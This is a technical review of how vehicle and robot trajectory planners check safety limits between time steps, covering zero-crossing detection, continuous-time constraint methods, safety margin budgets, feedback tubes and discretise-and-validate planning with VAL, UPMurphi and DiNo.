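1. Within each planning step, FS+ samples the simulated motion at short intervals. At each sample it tests whether the safety limits still hold, the goal is still ahead, and the same continuous processes are running.
2. It writes each comparison, such as "position is less than 10", as the difference between its two sides. A change in the sign of this difference is a zero crossing.
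3. If it finds a zero crossing, it ends the planning step at the last sample before the crossing and can choose a new action there.

In the boat example, the rudder had been straight since 600 s. With full planning steps of 100 s, the next decisions would have come at 2,000 s and 2,100 s. At 2,030 s, when the boat was about to sail past its goal, FS+ detected a zero crossing and turned the rudder.

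FS+ sometimes cuts a step short unnecessarily. In a second version of the problem, the boat had to stay outside a triangle, which means being beyond at least one of its three sides. FS+ requires the boat to stay beyond every side it was beyond at the start, so sailing around a corner can trigger a cut even if the boat never enters the triangle. These unnecessary cuts make the search longer but do not make the plan unsafe.

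The more serious weakness is that the program misses two crossings that occur between the same pair of samples. The 4.5 m car is clear of the obstacle at both checks, so the sign is the same and the program detects neither crossing. A planner that uses fixed time steps can miss events for the same reason, as can the event functions in MATLAB and SciPy, which look for sign changes between one integration step and the next.

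Ramirez and colleagues call such misses unavoidable, because no algorithm can find every crossing for arbitrary equations. However, the program can avoid them if the vehicle's top speed, v, is known. If the gap to the obstacle is d, the vehicle cannot reach it for at least d/v seconds, so the program can skip that far ahead and measure the gap again. With a gap of 100 m, the 20 m/s car needs no further check for 5 s. With a gap of 1 m, the next check comes after 0.05 s, and in the example it shows the car touching the obstacle. The program should stop and report a failure once the gap falls below a chosen margin, because otherwise the skips become ever shorter.

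### Building the limit into the optimisation

An optimiser can also enforce a limit between its time points without adding more points. In *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-Time Constraint Satisfaction*, Elango, Luo and colleagues (2024) do this by having the optimiser add up the violation over each interval. Successive convexification replaces a difficult optimisation problem with a series of convex problems that standard software can solve reliably. Each one approximates the original problem around the previous solution.

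To cover the time between points, the method adds a state y that records the accumulated violation:

y′ = max(0, g(x))²

The value of y stays constant while the vehicle obeys the limit, rises during a violation, and never falls. If y is the same at both ends of an interval, the limit held throughout, except possibly at isolated instants, which do not affect an integral. When the 4.5 m car drives through the obstacle, g rises to 3.25 m and falls back to zero within 0.325 s. This raises y by about 1.14 m²·s, so the collision is visible at the next time point.

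Requiring y not to rise at all would cause numerical trouble. The square has zero slope wherever the limit holds, so the constraint would give the optimiser no information about which changes to the plan are allowed. Elango and colleagues therefore let y rise by a small tolerance ε in each interval.

They also derive how large a violation the tolerance can hide. Suppose g changes by at most ω per second and reaches a peak of ĝ above zero. Since g cannot drop back to zero instantly, the area under its square is at least that of a triangle with height ĝ² and width ĝ/(2ω), which is ĝ³/(4ω). This area cannot exceed ε, so

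ĝ ≤ (4εω)^(1/3)

The bound applies if ε is at most ω²Δt³/4, where Δt is the shortest interval. For the car, ω is 20 m/s. With ε = 0.0001 m²·s, the largest possible violation is (0.008)^(1/3) = 0.2 m. If the planner tightens the limit by this amount, requiring g + 0.2 ≤ 0 instead of g ≤ 0, the original limit holds at every moment. The speed rule needed a margin of 5 m with the same 0.5 s step. Because of the cube root, reducing the margin from 0.2 m to 2 cm requires a tolerance a thousand times smaller.

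If ω is hard to estimate, Elango and colleagues suggest solving the problem repeatedly, with a smaller ε each time, until the measured violation is acceptable. This adds no time points.

Tightening moves the limit of an inequality constraint toward its safe side. It does not work for equality constraints, such as keeping a sensor pointed exactly at a target, because they have no safe side. For these, the planner can only keep the deviation small, though the equality can often be replaced with a narrow permitted range.

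### Results of continuous-time successive convexification

Elango and colleagues compared their method with one that enforced the limits only at the time points. They then simulated the motion between the points. In three of the problems, the simpler method found a cheaper plan by breaking limits:

| Problem | Cost, limits at time points only | Cost, limits throughout | Limits the cheaper plan broke |
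|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle among fixed obstacles | 5.06 | 47.91 | Minimum acceleration |
| Rocket landing on the Moon | 170.1 kg of fuel | 180.5 kg of fuel | Thrust and tilt |
| Rocket landing on Mars | 351 kg of fuel | 352.4 kg of fuel | Approach angle and minimum thrust |

In the first and most extreme result, the optimiser minimised total squared acceleration, and the vehicle had to accelerate at 0.5 m/s² or more, in any direction, at all times. Acceleration changed linearly between time points, so it could point in opposite directions at two consecutive points and pass close to zero in between. The optimiser exploited this, much as the one in Harzer and colleagues' example exploited integration errors.

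In a fourth problem, the vehicle had to pass ten obstacles that swung from side to side every 40 s. With ten time points, the simpler method found no physically meaningful plan because the points were too far apart to capture the obstacles' motion. The continuous-time method found one, and a tolerance of about 10⁻⁴ kept the violation below 1%.

A compiled version took 59 ms on average for the obstacle problem and 43 ms for the Moon landing, which is fast enough for many vehicles to replan while moving.

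The method still needs an independent check, for two reasons. First, the optimiser is guaranteed to settle on a solution, but not one that meets all the constraints. Second, the numerical integrator that calculates y also works in steps. Because y does not change on an open road, a variable-step integrator may take a long step and miss a brief collision. Limiting its step by the speed rule would prevent this. *Hierarchical Trajectory Planning of Floating-Base Multi-Link Robot for Maneuvering in Confined Environments* (2026) uses a similar integral and calls its calculation a sampling-based approximation.

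Other groups have extended the idea. Yuan and Yu combine violations of all the limits for several drones, including the distance between each pair, into one accumulated total. In their simulations, the drones obeyed the limits throughout, and planning was up to a hundred times faster than with the methods they compared it with, partly because they also used a better starting guess. *Sequential Convex Programming for 6-DoF Powered Descent Guidance* (2025) applies continuous-time constraints to rocket-landing limits that take effect only in certain states. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) covers rules about the order and timing of events.

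In OpenSCvx, the user wraps a limit in the function `ctcs` to enforce it continuously. Hayner and colleagues demonstrate this with a bead that slides down a wire as fast as possible, using time points only at the start and end. These two points are enough because the best wire angle changes linearly with time, and OpenSCvx interpolates the input linearly between points. A plan with more complicated inputs needs more points, even if its limits are enforced continuously.

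### Covering every moment with a finite set of conditions

For some problems, a finite number of conditions covers every moment without an integral. *FACTO* describes a trajectory by the coefficients of smooth functions and turns a robot arm's joint limits into a few conditions on those coefficients. Bernstein polynomials offer one way to do this. A polynomial written in Bernstein form never exceeds its largest coefficient over its interval. The exact position of the braking car, 20t − 2.5t², has the Bernstein coefficients 0, 40 and 40 over its four seconds, so the car never travels more than 40 m and is safe with an obstacle at 45 m. An engineer can apply the same test to the polynomials in a collocation plan, but it then checks the planned curve, not the replayed motion.

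Das, Ganguly and colleagues (2023), in *A novel trajectory optimization algorithm for continuous-time model predictive control*, prove a related result for linear equations of motion with convex limits. If N coefficients describe each of m inputs, it is enough to enforce the limits at m·N times, chosen to make the lowest achievable value of the objective function as high as possible. Finding these times requires a global search in which every trial is a separate optimisation. Das and colleagues use simulated annealing, a random search that may stop before it finds them, so the computed plan is not fully covered by the guarantee. They also consider the method too slow to run while the vehicle is moving.

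### Tests on hardware

Elango and colleagues, and Yuan and Yu, report only simulation results. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) includes hardware experiments with a controller that avoids moving obstacles hidden from its view. The paper's safety proof covers every moment of the look-ahead period, but the program that ran on the hardware enforced the limits only at sampled moments. *OcclusionCBF* acknowledges that this does not rule out violations between samples, so the experiments cannot confirm the continuous-time guarantee. Adding v·Δt/2 to each sampled distance limit would be a natural correction, though it would make the driving more cautious.

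Violations between time steps arise from how the plan is calculated, so replaying the plan in simulation at much shorter time steps is a better test for them than a few flights, where a brief violation might never happen near a real obstacle. Hardware tests are more useful for checking whether the optimiser meets its deadlines on the vehicle's own computer.

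## Setting the safety margin

A plan can pass every check so far with 10 cm to spare, and brakes slightly weaker than the model assumes would still cause a collision. The safety margin turns such errors into a required distance. Engineers set it in six steps:

1. List every error that could bring the vehicle closer to a limit than planned.
2. Bound each error and convert it into a distance.
3. Combine the distances into one margin, m.
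4. Tighten the planner's limit from g(x) ≤ 0 to g(x) + m ≤ 0.
5. Plan again with the tightened limit.
6. Replay the new plan and compare the remaining distance with the errors that the replay leaves out.

### A margin for the braking car

The error sizes in this budget are illustrative:

| Error | Assumed size | Calculation | Extra distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretisation | Time step of 0.05 s | 20 × 0.05 / 2 | 0.5 |
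| Weak brakes | 4.5 m/s² instead of 5 | 20² / (2 × 4.5) − 40 | 4.4 |
| Delay before the brakes act | 0.2 s | 20 × 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Localisation | 0.3 m | – | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 9.2 |

The car therefore needs about 49 m instead of 40 m. Discretisation error accounts for only about 5% of the margin. A time step of 1 s would raise that error to 10 m, more than the other three errors combined. Once the step is short, it makes more sense to reduce the larger errors. Halving the step again would save 0.25 m, while knowing the brakes' strength to within 5% would save 2.3 m.

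Suppose the obstacle is 49 m away. The tightened limit requires the planner to stop the car within 39.8 m. The speed-first planner predicts 39.5 m and accepts the plan. An accurate replay gives a stopping distance of 40 m, which leaves 9 m to the obstacle. The replay removes the discretisation error, so the plan passes if those 9 m cover the other three errors, which they do because those errors require 8.7 m.

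With the obstacle at 35 m, the car has to approach more slowly. It could stop in time from 18.7 m/s (67 km/h) if there were no errors, and from about 16.7 m/s (60 km/h) with them. At the lower speed the required margin is only 7.2 m, because every term except localisation depends on speed. Keeping the original 9.2 m would slow the car to 16 m/s for no benefit, so the margin needs recalculating whenever the plan changes.

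This budget has no v·Δt/2 allowance for movement between checks. The car never reverses, so it is closest to the obstacle at its final position, which the planner checks. A car that swerves around the obstacle would need the allowance.

Engineers can also easily count an error twice. If they measured the tracking error in a detailed simulation with slow brakes, that figure already includes the braking delay, so adding a separate margin for the delay would count it again.

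### Adding worst cases or combining random errors

Adding the four distances assumes that all the errors reach their worst values together. This is the safe choice when nobody knows how the errors are related, but it can be too cautious for independent random errors, which often partly cancel. The variances of independent errors add up, so their typical sizes combine as a root sum of squares:

m = √(e₁² + e₂² + … )

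When errors are independent, the safety margin can be the square root of the sum of their squares, so two errors of 1 m each need a margin of 1.4 m instead of the 2 m given by adding them. This formula assumes that each error averages zero and that all the error sizes are stated at the same number of standard deviations.

Applied to the whole braking budget, it gives 6.0 m, which is wrong. The 0.2 s delay occurs at every stop and always carries the car 4 m further. That leaves 2 m for everything else, and weak brakes alone need 4.4 m. The discretisation error is just as constant, because the same plan with the same time step always gives the same error. Constant errors have to be added in full:

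4.0 + 0.5 + √(4.4² + 0.3²) = 8.9 m

The saving over the worst-case sum is only 0.3 m, because one random term is much larger than the other.

Brake wear is random only across a fleet. A car with worn brakes has them at every stop, so a margin for that car should treat the wear as a constant error too. If the delay varies between 0.15 and 0.25 s, the average of 0.2 s is constant and only the variation of 0.05 s, or 1 m, belongs under the square root. It is better to include the average delay in the planner's model. The car still needs the same amount of road, but the margin no longer has to cover the average delay.

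Adding separate worst cases can also give too small a margin, because one error can increase the effect of another. Suppose the speedometer reads 0.5 m/s too low. This adds 2.0 m to the stopping distance on its own, but 2.35 m when combined with weak brakes and the delay. A replay with every error at its worst value includes this interaction.

### Probabilistic limits and Monte Carlo runs

Some errors, such as those caused by gusts of wind, have no useful worst case, because a margin for the strongest imaginable gust might ground the vehicle. A probabilistic limit instead requires the vehicle to stay safe with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the risk that the user accepts. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of how vehicles prepare for unexpected events, applies this condition to the whole run.

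A risk limit applied separately to each moment is much weaker than the same limit applied to the whole plan. If a plan has 100 checks and each allows a 1% risk, the total risk could reach 100%. Allowing 0.01% at each check keeps the total at or below 1%, however the errors are related. Risk also adds up across plans. A car that makes 50 emergency stops a day in testing, each with a 0.1% risk of collision, would have a collision about every 20 days.

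Engineers often estimate the probability with Monte Carlo runs. They replay the plan many times and draw new random values for the uncertain quantities in each run, as Leek and Eriksson did with air density. A constant delay stays the same in every run. Monte Carlo runs account for effects that the root sum of squares misses. For example, brakes that are 10% weaker add 4.4 m to the braking distance, but brakes that are 10% stronger save only 3.6 m.

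If N independent runs produce no collision, the collision probability is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. Random runs also rarely find the worst combinations of errors. If a collision requires three independent errors to be in the worst 5% of their ranges, only about one run in 8,000 will produce one. Adding some runs with deliberately bad combinations is therefore worthwhile.

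The calculated probability is only as accurate as the assumed distributions. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *TEOD-Planner*, trained a neural network to predict a small boat's position and heading errors over the next three seconds. They then used separate simulated voyages to calibrate an envelope around the predictions. In tests with clean position data, the actual errors stayed within the envelope for the full three seconds in 95.0% of the periods. When they added 3° of noise to the heading measurements, that figure fell to 0.14%.

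### Margins under feedback control

A feedback controller shrinks old errors while disturbances add new ones, so the margin can level off. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) uses a simple rule for a two-wheeled balancing robot:

δ(i+1) = α · δ(i) + δ(1)

Here δ(i) bounds the error after i steps, δ(1) is the most error a disturbance can add in one step, and α is the factor by which feedback shrinks the existing error. With α = 0.815, the bound levels off at δ(1)/(1 − 0.815), or 5.4 times δ(1). If existing errors stayed the same size, the bound would reach 20 times δ(1) after 20 steps and keep rising. If they grew by 10% per step, it would reach 57 times δ(1) after 20 steps.

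The paper's value of α looks too optimistic. The paper's condition on the controller shrinks the squared error by a factor of 0.815, so the error itself is only guaranteed to shrink by a factor of √0.815, or about 0.90. The bound then levels off at 10.3 times δ(1), almost twice as high as with the paper's α.

A tube is a region around the planned trajectory that always contains the vehicle if disturbances stay within their assumed bounds. Constraint tightening moves each limit inwards by the width of the tube, so the planner still optimises only one trajectory. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) tightens constraints by enlarging obstacles, as Schweidel and colleagues did, and also by moving the edges of the permitted area inwards.

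The planner's input limits also need tightening, because the controller needs spare steering and braking for its corrections. The braking car has no spare braking, because its plan uses the full 5 m/s². If the planner used only 4.5 m/s², the planned stop would take 44.4 m, but a car with 10% weaker brakes could still follow it, and a car with good brakes would have 0.5 m/s² left for corrections. The margin would then no longer need to include an allowance for weak brakes.

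A controller also acts on the vehicle's estimated position, which can differ from its true position. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) therefore tightens the limits further to account for this difference.

### A proven bound on tracking error

*Certified Zonotopic Reachability Analysis for Trajectory Tracking on Lie Groups* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) computes a tube for one planned trajectory. The method starts with a zonotope that contains all possible initial errors and advances it in steps of 0.01 s. At each step, it applies the equations for the error under feedback, then adds the largest effect of each disturbance and a bound on the remaining nonlinear terms. It also encloses the motion between steps, so the tube bounds the error at every moment.

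The method was tested on a simulated aircraft flying in two dimensions for 20 s. Disturbances could change each velocity component by up to 1 m/s and the turn rate by up to 0.1 rad/s. The tube around the planned path gave a bound of 1.28 m on the position error. Monte Carlo runs and deliberately bad disturbances produced errors of up to 1.15 m, so no valid bound could be much smaller. A method that uses one fixed ellipsoid for the whole flight gave a bound of 1.59 m.

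With an obstacle 1.3 m from the path, the plan was acceptable using the tube, which stayed clear, but not using the ellipsoid, which overlapped the obstacle. When Huang and colleagues raised the velocity disturbance to 5 m/s, the tube's bound grew to 8.04 m and the tube overlapped the obstacle too. This warning was correct, because some simulated flights entered the obstacle by up to 0.96 m.

The tube took 12 s to compute, and a version with a bound of 1.30 m took 1.2 s. Each new plan needs a new tube, whereas FaSTrack computes a single bound that covers every trajectory its planner can produce.

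One test on a real quadrotor used the largest disturbances from ten calibration flights to compute a tube for the drone's orientation. In eight more flights of the same manoeuvre, all 14,099 measured errors were inside the tube. The largest roll error was 10.4°, against a bound of 13.1°. The yaw bound was much looser, at 20.8° against a largest measured error of 6.6°. The flights did not test a bound on position, and wind stronger than in the calibration flights could invalidate the tube.

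### A margin that changes while driving

Bongard, Krieger and Lohmann (2026), in *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis*, let the margin depend on how hard a race car is driving. Their controller repeatedly plans the next 2.4 s and treats the size of the tube, σ, as an extra state:

σ′ = −ρ · σ + f_σ(x, u)

The tube size σ changes according to two terms. The first shrinks the tube through feedback. The second makes it grow, mostly in hard cornering, where a small error in tyre grip has a large effect. Each limit becomes g(x) + c·σ ≤ 0, where the constant c converts the tube size into the units of that limit. σ is zero at the start of each plan, so the car can still use its full grip at that moment.

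Bongard and colleagues designed the tube for errors of 2.5% in tyre force and disturbances of 150 N. In a simulated lap, they changed the tyre parameters by 5% and applied a disturbance of 200 N. The controller broke no limits, while the same controller without tightening broke its path and acceleration limits. In another test, they halved the grip of the rear tyres on part of a corner, and the car recovered with the tightened controller but spun with the other one.

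The median computing time rose only from 1.86 to 2.25 ms. The main drawback was that the car slowed down wherever it needed spare grip. The car also survived larger errors than it was designed for, which suggests that the margin was bigger than the design errors required.

All these tubes require bounds on the disturbances, which engineers often guess. Benders, Köhler and colleagues point out in *From Data to Safe Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) that an earlier quadrotor demonstration relied on extra margins of more than half a metre. They instead estimate the bounds from recorded flights and use those bounds to calculate the tightening, but they have tested this only in simulation.

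### Driving 2,000 planned paths

Having a simulated controller drive the planned paths shows how often the margin is too small. Wang, Fang and Zhang tested several planners this way in CARLA, a driving simulator, in *Self-Supervised Path Planning in Unstructured Environments via Global-Guided Differentiable Hard Constraint Projection* (January 2026). Each scenario had eight random obstacles in a 40 m by 20 m area, and a standard PID feedback controller followed the path.

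Hybrid A* searches through combinations of short drivable curves. Informed RRT* grows a random tree of straight connections. Nonlinear predictive control uses a model of the car to optimise a path. Wang and colleagues' own planner is a neural network followed by a step that corrects violations of the limits.

| Planner | Success on paper (%) | Success when driven (%) | Drop (percentage points) | Maximum sideways error (m) |
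|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid A* | 98.80 | 94.65 | 4.15 | 0.61 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 88.75 | 80.40 | 8.35 | 0.45 |
| Nonlinear predictive control | 82.35 | 74.48 | 7.87 | 0.24 |
| Informed RRT* | 86.26 | 62.55 | 23.71 | 0.61 |

Every planner produced some paths that reached the goal without a collision in planning but failed when the simulated car drove them. For Informed RRT*, more than a quarter of the paths that succeeded in planning failed when driven. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sharp turns that the car could not follow. The margin was probably also too small. The planner enlarged obstacles by 1.2 m and the car was 1.9 m wide, which left 0.25 m of clearance on each side, less than half the maximum sideways error.

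Predictive control followed its paths most accurately but still lost almost 8 points. Its waypoints were far apart, and Wang and colleagues warn that the car could hit an obstacle between them. However, most of this planner's failures occurred before tracking began, in the 17.65% of scenarios where it found no valid path.

Two of the other planners in the table lost less than the paper's own method, whose 8.35-point drop the paper calls "minimal". The difference between that drop and predictive control's is too small to matter, especially as the success rates for planned paths come from 20,000 scenarios and those for driven paths from 2,000. Hybrid A* was clearly the most reliable, but at about 12 s per path it is too slow for replanning while the vehicle is moving.

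### The cost of a large margin

A safety margin on both sides of a vehicle can make the planner reject a gap that the vehicle could safely pass through. If a car is 1.8 m wide and the margin is 0.5 m on each side, the planner treats every gap narrower than 2.8 m as blocked. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) warns that a planner with an overly conservative safety condition may report no solution when a collision-free path exists.

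Liu and colleagues' boat shows the cost of both extremes. They ran four planners in 30 simulated scenes with 100 obstacles each and a changing current:

| Allowance for tracking error | Reached the goal without contact (%) | Hit an obstacle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, exact hull shape | 10.0 | 90.0 |
| None, fixed enlargement of obstacles | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| Separate margins for position and heading | 80.0 | 3.3 |
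| One combined shape for both errors | 100.0 | 0.0 |

With separate margins, the boat rarely hit anything, but it failed to reach the goal in time in about one run in six. The combined shape covers every position the hull could take under both errors, so it adds space only in directions where the boat might need it. Another planner used the same error predictions so cautiously that the boat kept braking and ran out of time in all 30 trials.

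The learned obstacle-avoidance policy in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) had similar drawbacks. With the margin, its paths were about a fifth longer (0.57 to 0.59 m instead of 0.48 m). It had no collisions at the obstacle size used in training, but 5.7% of runs ended short of the goal, for reasons the paper does not establish.

Refusing a plan is safe only if the vehicle has a safe alternative, and a large safety margin can make one hard to find when an obstacle is near. *SANDO* (2026), a planner for drones among moving obstacles, enlarges each obstacle by the distance it could travel, plus 0.3 m for estimation and tracking errors on real hardware. In one flight, the drone detected an obstacle only 1.2 s before their closest approach. The enlarged obstacle then took up so much of the free space that replanning failed in 78% of attempts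 over the next 2.5 s, compared with 6.6% during the rest of the flight.

Unnecessary braking endangers the traffic behind. If a car brakes hard from 20 m/s and the driver behind takes one second to react, the second car travels 20 m before it starts to slow down. If the cars were 15 m apart and brake equally hard, the second will hit the first.

It is better to shrink the margin by reducing the errors or calculating their effect more precisely than to cut it without evidence, which would bring back the original risk. Bongard, Jank and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control for Autonomous Racing on Three-Dimensional Tracks*, note that the margin can shrink as the model gets closer to the real vehicle. When they added the effects of slopes and banking to the race car's model, the car's largest path errors in simulation fell and it remained stable at higher accelerations.

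The margin can also follow current conditions. *Tube-Based Robust Control Strategy for Vision-Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) updates its disturbance bounds from the curvature of the road, so the car does not have to use a sharp bend's margin on a straight road. The updated bounds can fluctuate and make the steering unstable, so the method smooths them. Engineers who validate a plan in advance can avoid this problem by calculating a separate margin for each part of the route.

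## When a plan fails: refining the time step and planning again

When a plan fails its replay, the usual first response is to shorten the planner's time step and plan again. A shorter step makes the prediction accurate enough for the planner to reject the failed plan and look for a better one. It does not fix the failed plan itself, because the braking car needs 40 m to stop whatever step the planner uses. Mesh refinement is used for optimised trajectories, and the standard method for symbolic plans is a loop called "discretise and validate".

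### The discretise-and-validate loop

Della Penna, Magazzeni and Mercorio (2011), in *A universal planning system for hybrid domains*, describe the loop for problems written in PDDL+:

1. Choose a coarse time step, and a coarse rounding for the continuous quantities.
2. Convert the problem into a model with a finite number of states.
3. Search that model for plans.
4. Check the plans against the original continuous problem with the validator VAL.
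5. If the plans fail, or the search finds none, choose a finer discretisation and return to step 2.

The user has to supply the first discretisation. Della Penna and colleagues note that the hardware often suggests one.

Their planner, UPMurphi, does the conversion and the search. It generates every state that the model can reach within a fixed number of steps, then works backwards from the goal states to find the best action in each state. This produces a separate plan for every reachable state from which the vehicle can still reach the goal, which may mean millions of plans for one problem.

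Rounding needs as much care as the time step. Suppose a heater draws 0.4 units of charge per hour, the time step is half an hour, and the model rounds the charge to the nearest 0.5. Each step should lower the charge by 0.2, but rounding returns the charge to its previous value, so the battery in the model never runs down. Shortening the time step alone makes this worse because each drop becomes even smaller. The rounding unit has to be much smaller than the change in one step.

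### How VAL checks a plan

The validator VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) treats the start and end of each action as instantaneous changes. Between two changes, the quantities follow one set of differential equations. For each interval, VAL solves the equations, checks the conditions that must hold throughout, and updates the quantities to their values at the end. It then applies the next action if its preconditions hold. After the last action, it checks whether the goal has been met.

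VAL can solve the equations exactly if no quantity's rate of change depends on the quantity itself, directly or through other quantities, and the rates use only basic arithmetic without division by a changing quantity. Every quantity is then a polynomial in time. The braking car meets both conditions, because its position depends on its speed and its speed depends only on a constant. Air resistance would break the first condition by making the car's speed affect its own rate of change. VAL can still solve certain equations of that kind exactly if their solutions are exponential. For certain others, Howey and colleagues use the Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method, a variable-step numerical integrator. They needed numerical solutions for parts of Beagle 2's power model.

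The way an engineer writes the equations can decide which method applies. By Torricelli's law, a tank drains more slowly as its level V falls:

V′ = −2k·√V

Here k depends on the tank and the size of the hole. In this form, V affects its own rate. An equivalent form uses the time t since the tank started to drain and its initial level V₀:

V′ = 2k · (k·t − √V₀)

The rate now depends only on a clock, so V is a polynomial and VAL can solve the equation exactly.

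VAL checks conditions over whole intervals by finding the moments at which an expression crosses zero. Howey and colleagues give an example in which t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 must hold for t between 0 and 3. The condition fails from about t = 0.34 to t = 1.31, and at t = 1 the expression is −1. A check at only the two ends would miss this, because the expression is 1 at the start and 73 at the end.

VAL can also check conditions that can be met in more than one way, such as the rule that Ramirez and colleagues' boat must be beyond at least one side of the triangle. It finds the times when each alternative holds and tests whether those times together cover the whole interval, so the boat may go from being beyond one side to being beyond another at a corner.

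Della Penna and colleagues rely on VAL to prove their plans sound because it solves the equations analytically, but this argument applies only to the equations that VAL solves exactly. For the rest, a pass is equivalent to an accurate replay, which has its own numerical error. VAL also has to locate the zero crossings numerically, so it may wrongly reject a condition that is only narrowly met.

### Experiments with UPMurphi

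In the first experiment, a generator has to run for 100 s and burns one unit of fuel per second. Its tank holds 60 units, and two spare tanks hold 25 units each. The planner chooses when to refuel and for how long, and the fuel flows according to Torricelli's law. The second problem in the table involves a simplified Mars lander based on Beagle 2. The lander has to prepare and make two observations without letting its battery fall too low. A Martian day lasts ten time units in this model.

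| Problem | Time step | Reachable states | Plans | Synthesis time (s) | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 5 s | 26,276 | 0 | 3.7 | no |
| Generator | 2.5 s | 399,189 | 10,015 | 20.7 | no |
| Generator | 1 s | 29,119,047 | 126,553 | 1,430 | yes |
| Lander | 0.5 units | 2,793,620 | 699,595 | 82 | no |
| Lander | 0.1 units | about 31 million | over 5 million | under 2,400 | yes |

The modeling of fuel flow is a likely reason for the invalid generator plans. Suppose a spare tank takes 25 s to empty, and the model holds the flow constant during each step at the rate from the start of that step. The model then transfers 30 units from the 25-unit tank with a step of 5 s, 27.5 units with a step of 2.5 s, and 26 units with a step of 1 s. The three tanks together hold only 10 units more than the generator burns, so a few units of nonexistent fuel can make an impossible schedule appear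 valid. With a step of 1 s, the error is small enough for the 10-unit margin to cover.

Making the planner's time step five times shorter produced about 1,100 times as many states, and planning took almost 400 times as long. Replaying one finished plan with a step five times shorter takes only about five times as long. It therefore makes sense to replay plans routinely at very short steps, but to shorten the planner's step only when a check shows it is necessary.

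The third problem shows that a long step can remove every solution. Two hoses have to keep three leaking tanks above their minimum levels for 60 s while the water stays below 65 °C. UPMurphi found no plan with a step of 5 s, invalid plans with 2.5 s, and valid ones with 1 s. Without a hose, the first tank reaches its minimum after 1 s, the second after 1.3 s and the third after 3.5 s. If the planner can move the hoses only every 5 s, whichever tank starts without one falls below its minimum before the first move, however accurate the simulation is.

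This also weakens Della Penna and colleagues' conclusion that the lander could not complete its tasks from the roughly 84% of reachable states that no valid plan covered. The search shows this only for the discretised model and a horizon of 200 steps. VAL checked only the plans that UPMurphi found, so it could not check any that the discretisation had ruled out.

Della Penna and colleagues also compared UPMurphi's predicted values with VAL's. For the battery charge, the normalised error was at most 2% and averaged 0.18%. For the solar power supply, they report a maximum of 0.6% and an average of 0.74%, but an average cannot exceed the maximum, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

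### Events that fall between clock ticks

UPMurphi's model triggers events only at the start of each time step, so a condition that becomes true and then false again within a step triggers nothing.

Suppose a drone is descending at 4 m/s while its rotors accelerate it upwards at 8 m/s². It sinks 1 m in half a second and is back at its original height after one second. An alarm should go off if it sinks more than 0.5 m. With a tick of 1 s, the alarm does not go off, even if the model calculates the height exactly, because the drone is at its original height at both ticks. Between them, it is too low for about 0.7 s. With a tick of 0.5 s, the alarm goes off about 0.35 s late.

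A hidden event can matter more than a small error in position because it may change everything that follows. If the alarm switches off a motor but the model misses the alarm, the model continues with the motor running. Long ticks also stretch short actions. A heater that should run for 0.4 s has to run for a full second if actions can start and end only at ticks one second apart. Della Penna and colleagues suggest comparing the events VAL finds with those in the discretised model, and shortening the tick if any are missing from the model.

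*Validating Plans with Exogenous Events* (2004), also by Howey, Long and Fox, explains how VAL finds events. It searches the interval between two actions for the earliest event, advances to that moment, and applies the event's effects. It then searches the rest of the interval again, because the event may have altered how fast the quantities change. An event can happen again only after its condition has become false and then true again.

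Two situations remain difficult. If two events happen almost together, a small numerical error can reverse their order, and the rest of the plan may depend on that order. VAL may also fail unpredictably or never finish if a model produces infinitely many events in a finite time, such as the ever-smaller bounces of a ball. Howey and colleagues advise modellers to avoid such series, for instance by letting the ball come to rest below a certain speed.

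### Searching fewer states

UPMurphi examines states without estimating how close they are to the goal. *Heuristic Planning for PDDL+ Domains* (Piotrowski, Fox and colleagues, 2016) introduces DiNo, a planner that uses the same loop but adds this estimate. For each state, DiNo solves an easier version of the problem, in which actions never make a fact false and only the highest and lowest possible values of each quantity are recorded. DiNo then uses the number of steps to the goal in the easier version to guide its search in the real one. When no action looks useful, it lets time pass.

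This helps most when a vehicle has to wait. In one set of 20 problems, a rover needs sunlight to send its data, and sunrise is between 50 and 1,000 time units away. DiNo solved all 20. UPMurphi solved only one, because its search included the option of switching on the batteries at every time step of the night.

Another set of problems models a spacecraft that fires its thrusters to land from heights of 100 to 2,000 m. DiNo solved 18 of the 20 problems and UPMurphi solved nine. On the ninth problem, DiNo took 1.6 s and UPMurphi took 975 s. DiNo's times were erratic, rising from 3 s on the seventeenth problem to 2,235 s on the eighteenth. On a simple car problem, where the estimate gave no useful guidance, DiNo was up to 26 times slower than UPMurphi.

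A faster search does not make the plans more accurate. Some of DiNo's generator plans were invalid with a step of 1 s, and Piotrowski and colleagues had to shorten it to 0.5 s. They kept the 1 s step for the landings, although gravity changes the spacecraft's speed by almost 10 m/s each step. If a model updates the height using only the speed at the start of each step, the height is off by about 5 m per step in free fall. An engineer should replay such a plan with a much shorter step and check the height and speed at touchdown.

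### Separate steps for simulating and deciding

The hose problem needed frequent decisions, while the generator problem needed an accurate calculation of the flow. A planner with a single time step has to make it short enough for both decisions and simulation. The planner ENHSP, like that of Ramirez and colleagues, uses a short step for simulation and a longer one for decisions.

Even two time steps can be too few, as Cardellini, Maratea and colleagues show in *Taming Discretised PDDL+ through Multiple Discretisations* (2024). In their example, two rovers have to meet at a base camp to exchange a tool. Both travel at 1 m/s, and their batteries must stay above 20%. The red rover works 12 m from the camp and uses 20% of its battery per metre. In one version of the problem, the green rover works 1.2 km away and uses 0.2% per metre. On a full battery, the red rover can drive for 4 s before it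 has to recharge, so it needs a decision at least that often. The green rover can drive for 400 s. Its journey would contain 400 decision points if both rovers had to use the red rover's step of 3 s, but it contains only four with its own step of 300 s.

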